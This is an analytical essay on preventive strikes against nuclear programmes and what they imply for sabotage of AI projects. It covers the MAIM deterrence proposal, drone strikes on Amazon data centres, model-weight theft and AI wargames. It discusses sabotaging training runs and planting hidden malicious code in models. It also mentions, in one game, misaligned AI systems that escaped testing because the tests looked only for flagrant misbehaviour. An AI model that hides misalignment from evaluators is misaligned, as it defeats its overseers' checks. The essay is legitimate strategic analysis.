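On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq. Israel knew the reactor's exact location and its official purpose, which was research. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were responsible for checking that Iraq did not use it to make weapons, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin did not believe that inspections would stop Saddam Hussein. He also wanted to act before the reactor started running, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

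How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. Supporters of the raid note that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, add that France refused to go on helping the Iraqi programme. Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that the attack triggered a weapons programme where none had existed. Using Iraqi sources, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) similarly finds that Iraq's earlier effort had been drifting and that Saddam ordered a secret uranium enrichment programme after the raid. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that this programme was much larger than outsiders had realised. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or not at all.

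Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor had a simpler outcome. Earlier that year Israel obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, showing a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. Fuhrmann notes that Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the reactor alone on 6 September and said nothing publicly, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another reactor.

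Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably in 2009 and 2010. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. The worm took over the industrial controllers that set the speed of the plant's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning very fast. It made them spin too fast and then too slowly, and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials believed they had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), pointing out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. Iran did not go to war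 over the attack.

### The attacks on Iran

By June 2025 Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that a weapon needs, but denied that it wanted a bomb. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah during 2024, so an attack looked easier than it had for years. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Israeli military called its operation pre-emptive, but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* describes Prime Minister Netanyahu's reasoning as closer to preventive self-defence.

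President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was probably closer to two years. American intelligence agencies later settled on a figure in between. They had thought before the strikes that Iran could build a weapon in three to six months if it chose to, and afterwards they put the time at nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

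The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, beginning a much larger war in which Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and with it about a fifth of the world's oil supply. After two months the intelligence estimate had not changed. The American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily destroy. The enriched uranium was probably in tunnels too deep for bombs to reach. It is also easy to move, since Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that the cylinders holding it are about the size of scuba tanks.

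These estimates measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, not how long the attacks have kept it from having one. Iranian officials said in 2025 that the damage had stopped all enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In October 2026, 16 months after the first strikes, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, as Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported. Iran may have held back because it expected its enemies to bomb whatever it rebuilt. Israel also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector quoted by the Miami Herald, thinks their deaths make it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

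The attackers delayed Iran's nuclear programme but lost information about it, so a government deciding whether to attack again would know less than it did before the first attack. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. Iran has not let inspectors into its enrichment sites since. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium to other uses.

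### What makes an attack more likely

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A state was more likely to do either if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the state with the programme had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign-policy interests differed widely. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

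A follow-up study counted 16 attacks on nuclear programs from 1942 to 2007, most of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. Horschig counts 70 from 1942 to early 2024, because she includes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, which are the most common method on her list. By this broader count, covert attacks are fairly common between hostile states. Open attacks in peacetime are very rare, and Fuhrmann and Kreps knew of only two by 2012, Osirak and al-Kibar.

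There are so few events that a handful of cases can determine a result. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same figure for violent conflict, but did not check whether different assumptions would change it. Iraq, Iran, Israel and the United States appear repeatedly among the cases, so the predictors may partly reflect features of the Middle East. The list of attacks that governments considered is also incomplete, since it depends on what they have declassified or admitted.

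The finding about retaliation is the hardest to believe. In Fuhrmann's own case histories, Washington decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Both can be true if states seldom consider attacking a target that could do them terrible harm. Such targets would then barely appear among the cases, and retaliation would look unimportant in the statistics because fear of it had already kept states from considering an attack.

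Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2012 analysis of Iran is a fair test of the approach, since it was published 13 years before Israel attacked. They thought an attack less likely than the press suggested, mainly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. But the two countries fired missiles at each other in 2024, the year before the attack. Their warning that bombing would achieve less in Iran than it had in Iraq or Syria has held up well. They reasoned that Iran had dispersed its programme over many sites and might have others that nobody knew about.

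The follow-up study found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed nuclear programmes, and that the successful ones came long before the target was close to a bomb. These early attacks were also the hardest to justify, because nobody could show that a threat was near. This suggests that an attack on a rival's AI programme would be most likely to succeed while most of the attacking government's own ministers still doubted that the programme was a threat.

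### What carries over to AI

The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their foreign-policy interests differ widely. By Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors, both facts make an attack more likely in either direction. An attack is also more likely when the target is an autocracy, so the predictors make an American attack on a Chinese AI programme more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. But Fuhrmann and Kreps's data cover targets without nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and this difference matters more than any of the predictors.

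Intelligence agencies misjudged nuclear progress even when they had photographs of the right place. In 1964 the Americans could see China's test site at Lop Nur but misjudged its progress with uranium. An advance in AI methods would be at least as easy to miss. A nuclear test, however, shows that a state has a working bomb. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within days, and both governments then knew that the Soviet Union had one. AI has no equivalent event that would show a rival it was too late to attack.

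Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria were each the one facility their country's nuclear programme depended on. Iran had at least six important facilities when Fuhrmann listed them in 2012. A national AI effort spread over many commercial data centres is more like Iran's programme, though gathering it at a single guarded site would make it more like Osirak. Chip supply is more concentrated than data centres, and its closest nuclear parallel is the plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme with heavy water. Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked the plant and its shipments repeatedly between 1942 and 1944, and one heavy air raid set production back by only a few months.

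Civilian use gave nuclear facilities little protection. Iraq repeatedly bombed the power station that a West German company was building for Iran at Bushehr, and Osirak was formally a civilian reactor. A 1977 treaty restricts attacks on nuclear power stations because of the radiation they could release. Attacking a data centre carries no comparable danger, and Iran struck data centres in 2026, so at least one government regards them as targets. Rendall and colleagues may therefore overestimate how much looking harmless would protect an AI programme from a rival that already believed it was dangerous.

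What an attacker gains from a delay depends on how fast the technology is moving. A six-month delay made little difference to Iran's nuclear programme, which had taken decades, and the attackers struck again within a year. A six-month halt to the best American AI projects would remove most of the current lead over China, provided that Chinese laboratories could carry on undisturbed. The same halt would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. The prospect of a modest delay could therefore be a much stronger motive for attacking AI projects than it was for attacking a reactor. The attacker would also have far less time to prepare than Israel had before its raid on Osirak, which it watched for years and rehearsed attacking.

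Model weights are roughly comparable to the uranium that survived in Iran. Both are small and valuable, and both can outlast the buildings that hold them. But a laboratory can keep full copies of its weights in ten places, while Iran can only divide its one stock of uranium among sites. The laboratory would still need chips to run the weights, just as Iran needs centrifuges to finish enriching its uranium.

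The biggest difference is that open attacks on nuclear programmes have fallen almost entirely on states without nuclear weapons. Among the few exceptions, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991 and missed. In 2026 Iran struck the town of Dimona, which Iranian state television called retaliation for an attack on Natanz, according to The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Both attacked during wars in which others were already bombing them. Nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every kind of attack. *Tempting fate* (Avey, 2019) examines why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, as China did when it fought American troops in Korea in 1950. But those conflicts did not threaten the nuclear state's survival. Horschig's list also includes covert attacks on a nuclear-armed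 state, namely cyberattacks on American national laboratories in 2022.

The United States and China both had nuclear weapons long before the AI race began, so the closest precedents are the American debate after 1949 about attacking the Soviet Union and the Soviet threats against China in 1969. Neither led to an attack. In both cases, the state considering an attack feared that its rival would become harder to fight, but did not expect to lose its own ability to retaliate. A state that was behind in AI and expected its deterrent to fail would have a stronger reason to attack than Eisenhower or the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had. There is no historical case of a nuclear-armed state believing that its deterrent was about to fail.

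## Sabotage of AI projects: could it work, and could it deter?

Governments have sometimes sabotaged a rival's nuclear programme when they would not risk attacking it openly, as in the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran. Sabotage is cheaper than war, and the victim's leaders can more easily choose not to retaliate than after an air raid. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make sabotage a standing threat against any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. Its supporters think the threat could keep the peace between the United States and China. Critics doubt that the sabotage would work, and some think that threatening it could start a war.

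### The proposal

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because a rival that keeps control can dominate everyone else, and an AI that escapes control may endanger every country. A government can therefore decide to stop the rival's project without working out which is more likely.

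They expect the government to start with spying and escalate if the project continues. It would first covertly sabotage a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically strike data centres or their power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to stop, and one of them may be enough.

The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because their projects are fairly easy to sabotage. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in TIME for a wider public, makes the weaker claim that MAIM will become the default as governments realise what is at stake. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because a data centre's vulnerability deters its owner only if the owner expects an attack, and Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that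 countries do not yet operate by MAIM's principles.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to make the threat safer. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how the attacks would escalate. Companies would build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would not protect them so heavily that a rival became alarmed. Inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, would eventually check what the chips were doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty. They want MAIM to last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

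Advising a country to leave its most valuable laboratories open to attack is unusual. A laboratory that Chinese agents can sabotage may also be vulnerable to criminals and terrorists. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends an AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

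The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. MAD deters by punishment, because the prospect of retaliation gives a government good reason not to attack, even though retaliation cannot undo a nuclear attack. MAIM mostly deters by denial, since the sabotage would aim to stop the rival from reaching superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, although preventive attack is the more accurate term.

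According to Wildeford and Delaney, mutual assured destruction worked because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's own weapons will survive and get through to devastate the attacker. Both governments also understand all this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI sabotage lacks or may lack each of these features. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They think a saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack, because it acts first, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage.

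They are right about the weapons. But they also want states to use early, mild attacks to warn the leading state that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning. If a training run fails and the engineers blame faulty chips, their government learns nothing about its rival's resolve. If they suspect sabotage but cannot trace it, they may blame the wrong country. Russia, for example, might gain from damaging an American project if Washington blamed Beijing.

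The two kinds of deterrence also differ in timing. A state with missile submarines at sea can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate tomorrow. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival reaches superintelligence, because the rival could then block the attack, as Michael Mazarr of RAND notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

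### Three steps to American restraint

In an essay for IAPS, an AI policy research organisation, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps. He assumes the United States is ahead, although the roles could be reversed.

First, China expects that if only the United States has superintelligence, the Communist Party will lose power or the country will stop being a great power. China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. Finally, the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Delaney gives the first step a probability of about 70%. He gives the second about 60% if the first holds, and the third about 60% if both earlier steps hold. Multiplied together, these make about 25%. The same figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

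| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay the US by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays the US, which keeps going | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China delays the US, which backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

On these figures, China imposes a serious delay in 42% of cases, and in two fifths of those the United States continues anyway. That outcome could be a long covert struggle or a war. The figures can be consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is improbable, because cyberattacks alone could cause the delay. Delaney considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes, and missile strikes more likely than nuclear ones.

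The percentages are one researcher's judgement. He treats the steps as largely independent, but notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would never back down, the second probability should fall along with the third.

### Would China know in time?

The size of the American lead in AI is what matters to China, since the United States would gain little by reaching superintelligence only a week earlier. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a large gap will open, since none did from 2022 to 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence explosion could open one, and that most leading companies plan to automate AI research.

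China would also have to notice this happening, and Delaney thinks it probably would if the transition took months or years. China might learn of a sudden algorithmic breakthrough too late to respond, but a slower transition might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM therefore depends on AI progressing fast enough to frighten the state that is behind, yet slowly enough to give it time to respond.

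The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either country can watch the other well enough. A foreign intelligence service can count chips and data centres, but progress may depend just as much on new algorithms and model designs, which are harder to see. His example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It had cost much less than comparable American models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. R1 did not put China ahead, so the surprise did the United States little harm, but it shows that American analysts could misjudge a company they had good reason to watch.

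Arnold adds that China would have to monitor at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. American spies would probably find Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate, although many Chinese companies publish their models. Either government might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Spying could also increase tension, because an agent sent to check on a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods.

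Poor information can lead a government to miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose China watches 100 large American training runs, five of which are real bids for superintelligence. Its analysts recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary run for one 10% of the time. On average they will raise 14 alarms, and more than nine will be false. If the Chinese government thinks domination would be five times as bad as the consequences of attacking, and is sure an attack would work, it should attack whenever it is more than 20% sure that a threat is real. An alarm makes it 32% sure. It would therefore act on every alarm, and about two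 thirds of its targets would be ordinary training runs.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say any race for superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not show that MAIM reduces it. A government that has publicly promised to attack dangerous projects may feel it cannot wait for better evidence without looking weak.

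Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept them. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), finds this circular, because a state that wants to threaten only dangerous projects may need inspectors to identify them. It could instead threaten unrelated targets until its rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

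### When should a rival act?

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He thinks this stage would probably last for months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis thinks a state that waited this long would be acting at the last possible moment. Systems that write software for customers could switch to designing their own successors with little outward sign. They might soon afterwards produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

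A laboratory could also approach a rival's red line in small steps. If AI does 40% of its research this spring, 55% in the autumn and 70% a year later, no single increase looks worth a war. The rival could instead set its red line at an earlier capability, such as skill at programming, but developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also improve a model considerably after its initial training, when a foreign government may think it knows how capable the model is.

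Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasters expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft.

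In both examples, the threatened state can comply without giving up much. Russia does not need to fly through NATO airspace, and hardly any government would benefit from blacking out American cities in peacetime. But AI companies make money from each improvement to their models, and many of those improvements would also help automate research. A vague threat might lead a company to give up useful work, but it might also lose credibility as companies kept improving their models without being attacked.

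Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to legal terms such as "reasonable", which constrain people although no statute defines them exactly. But courts decide what is reasonable, and both parties usually accept the ruling, whereas no court could settle a dispute between the United States and China over a training run.

Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use today's safe applications.

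### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can seriously harm today's AI projects. The best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money that it would rather use to stay ahead.

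Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined country to recover from sabotage. It could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere, and it might learn to spread one training run over many sites. Abecassis adds that engineers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier copy of the model if something goes wrong. Malicious software would have to spread across different kinds of hardware owned by different companies, and operators could switch off the power before it reached every machine. He therefore expects sabotage to slow AI development but not stop it.

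Suppose the leader's project needs another 12 months of work, and each successful attack delays it by four months. Three attacks would double the time it needs. Two would be enough to erase a seven-month lead if the leader did not retaliate. But if the leader retaliated and slowed the laggard equally, both would reach superintelligence later and in the same order. A laggard that wanted to overtake the leader would have to be better at sabotage or better protected against it. One that only wanted time to negotiate might be satisfied with a delay on both sides.

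Delaney suggests that China could also undermine trust in an American model by planting hidden malicious code in it, or simply by claiming to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to use the model for military planning, and engineers would find it hard to prove that it contained no such code. The laboratory could keep selling the model to ordinary customers, but the United States would lose some of the military advantage that had worried China.

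### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the second day of that year's war with Iran, Iranian missiles and drones hit targets in and around Dubai. Customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, began to lose service in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit data centres in the Emirates, causing sparks and fire. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, about 60 cloud services went down.

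On 2 March Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the Emirates and that another had landed close to a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply, according to a company statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage. *Iran Struck AWS Facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says that banks, payment systems, taxi apps and food-delivery services all had trouble, and describes the strikes as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

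Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that Amazon did not confirm whether its buildings had suffered direct damage this time. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported that, more than three weeks after the first strikes, Amazon was still asking customers to move their work out of the affected regions and would not say how long the new disruption might last.

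The attacks support the claim that large data centres are hard to protect. Drones damaged three sites belonging to one of the world's richest companies, and the damage in Bahrain came from a near miss. The attacks also show that hitting a data centre that serves banks and shops can affect many civilians. Hendrycks and his co-authors would put AI data centres in remote places to limit deaths, but this would not protect distant customers who depended on the same machines.

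They are weaker evidence about a large training site. Amazon could move a bank's software to another country because the software needs relatively few machines. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips working together, and its owner may not have another site with enough of them idle. A strike might therefore interrupt training for longer than it interrupted banking. But the laboratory could keep copies of the unfinished model elsewhere and continue on fewer chips. The time needed to restore full speed would depend mainly on how many chips the strike destroyed and how soon the laboratory could buy more. Amazon's statements about the Gulf give little information about either.

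Distance also makes the Gulf a poor model for a strike on the United States. Dubai is a short drone flight from Iran, but China would probably need very long-range missiles or agents inside the United States to hit a data centre in Texas. American officers could not rule out that an approaching missile carried a nuclear warhead. Iran was also already under attack when it struck, so its decision is weak evidence about whether a government at peace would strike to stop a training run.

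### Would the United States back down?

Delaney gives two main reasons why a Chinese threat to attack might persuade the United States to limit its AI. The American public would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences, so Washington might think China was bluffing. A president might also refuse a good settlement because it looked like surrender.

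Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that the threat of sabotage gives the leading state little reason to stop its AI programme voluntarily. It would lose the programme whether it gave it up or had it destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the leader, the programme costs 10, and trying for superintelligence always provokes an attack. If stopping brings the leader nothing, it should stop only if it thinks the attack is more than 90% likely to succeed. That changes if the attack would also cause other damage, or if the leader gets something in return for stopping, such as a secure share of the benefits of slower development:

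| Other damage from the attack | Value of a deal if the leader stops | Leader stops if the attack is more likely to succeed than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 25 | 0 | 65% |
| 0 | 30 | 60% |
| 25 | 30 | 35% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the two camps disagree. Abecassis thinks sabotage is too unreliable to deter by denial alone, so a state would also have to threaten punishment and attack targets unrelated to AI. That would make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to lead to agreements with inspections, which would give the leader something in return for restraint. In the table, a deal worth 30 gives the leader slightly more reason to hold back than extra damage worth 25, and it doesn't require bombing a city's power stations. But each state has to believe that the other will keep the deal.

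Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a leader that refused to stop. The leader would have to spend money on defence, and might choose safer research methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. If it protected its projects heavily and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This last argument is weak, because companies also have ordinary reasons to protect data centres, such as crime and terrorism, and since March 2026 the threat of drones as well.

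The most serious objection is that the threats could start a war. Rehman and his colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near paranoia. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American government said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

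Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view eventually, as they accepted MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may do so, but the danger depends on how the victim sees the attack. If a Chinese missile killed workers at an American data centre, few Americans would care that Beijing considered it self-defence. The superpowers went through years of tension and the Cuban missile crisis before they learned to live with MAD, and there might not be that much time during an intelligence explosion.

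The case for MAIM is stronger when the alternative is an uncontrolled race. Without agreed limits or any communication, a frightened state might still attack, and its rival would have even less idea why. Whether MAIM is better depends on how much its threats add to the danger. Wildeford and Delaney describe a different strategy, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide how far its work has got. They admit that this is risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

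Delaney thinks the choice also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay. Only someone who thought the safety problem almost hopeless at the present pace would accept some missile strikes in order to slow AI development.

### Stealing the model instead

A laggard that mainly wants to avoid being dominated may do better to steal the leader's AI than to destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney think that, with current security, China could very likely steal an American model. A theft need not kill anyone, and the leader may not discover it for some time. Theft also gives the laggard a working system, while sabotage at best takes one away from the leader. In a comment on their article, a reader defending MAIM argued that stealing weights is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

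Stealing a model would narrow the gap only for a while. China has fewer advanced chips, so it could run fewer copies of the same model and would make slower progress with them. To keep up, it would have to steal repeatedly. Suppose China stole the best American model once a month during an intelligence explosion running at ten times today's pace, and made no progress of its own between thefts. Just before each theft, it would be behind by ten months of progress at today's pace, which is more than its lag in 2026. Monthly theft would still leave it far closer to the leader than a single theft would.

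Each theft would also increase the danger from the AI itself. A second government would be running a model that might be hard to control, and might understand it less well than the people who built it. The thief would also have to consider whether the Americans had expected the theft and altered the model.

Theft and sabotage often require the same access to a laboratory's computers, so the leading state cannot easily tell a thief from a saboteur, and better security would obstruct both. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' work or steal their best models. Completely securing its laboratories would preserve the leader's advantage but remove two alternatives that such a country might have preferred to war.

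## What wargames, simulations and written scenarios have found

Some researchers have tried to learn what a state losing an AI race would do by putting people in its position and watching what they choose. In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments or companies, read about a crisis and say how they would respond, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. No lives are at stake, so the players' choices are weaker evidence than a government's decisions in a real crisis. But players react to each other under time pressure, which a mathematical model leaves out.

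### Intelligence Rising

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and his colleagues created Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), there are typically four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. The teams choose what to research and how to use their money and influence, and the facilitators decide the results, partly by rolling dice. The technologies that teams can research form a tree that ends in AI powerful enough to transform the world.

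In 2024 Gruetzemacher and three co-authors reviewed 43 games that they and other facilitators had run over four years. In these games, states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. Players also made many international agreements, which were often fragile, and good cybersecurity mattered a great deal. These findings rest on the facilitators' experience of running the games, so they don't provide a rate at which states that fell behind turned to conflict.

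Some features of the game make conflict more likely. Its designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI as well as to explore possible futures. A losing team can also see from the technology tree that transformative AI is possible and roughly how far away it is, neither of which a real cabinet would know.

The length of the session may matter even more. Suppose a war would gain a team 50 points at once but lose it 20 points a turn for five turns, through lost trade and rebuilding. A government that had to live through all five turns would lose 100 points, so it would stay at peace, but a team that knows the game will end in two turns would lose only 40 and so come out ahead by attacking. Players who care about their country's imagined future may hold back anyway, although the rules don't reward them for it.

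Other features of the game make peace more likely. Players can walk across the room to negotiate, and they know their opponents are colleagues or fellow students. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues also built an online version, but told Axios that the board game's results were more instructive. If the same rules produce different results online, personal contact is probably affecting what the teams do, and two governments in a crisis would have much less of it.

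Players in other exercises have attacked AI projects directly. In one game, according to a participant, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. The American laboratories had failed to notice that their AI systems were misaligned, because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour that the systems would have avoided anyway. This was a single game, but it shows that players can think of the limited strike that Katzke and Futerman worry about.

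### RAND's simulated White House meetings

RAND runs a larger series, called Day After AGI, in which players act as senior American officials. Each session is modelled on the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet members agree on advice for the president. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Sessions last two hours, which implies about 13 players in each. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. RAND funds the centre's work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

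*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a race. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

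Players often wanted to invest more in American AI and relax energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed mainly about how AGI would benefit whoever got it first. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have had to bypass the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

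The players all had the same intelligence reports but made different recommendations because they held different beliefs about the technology. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the decision to attack depends on what leaders think AGI will do. The players also struggled to decide whether to believe the technical claims. The Chinese programme was plausible only if AGI was possible within a year, and the American company had an obvious financial reason to claim success. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Without that ability, a real committee might base its advice on whichever expert sounded most confident.

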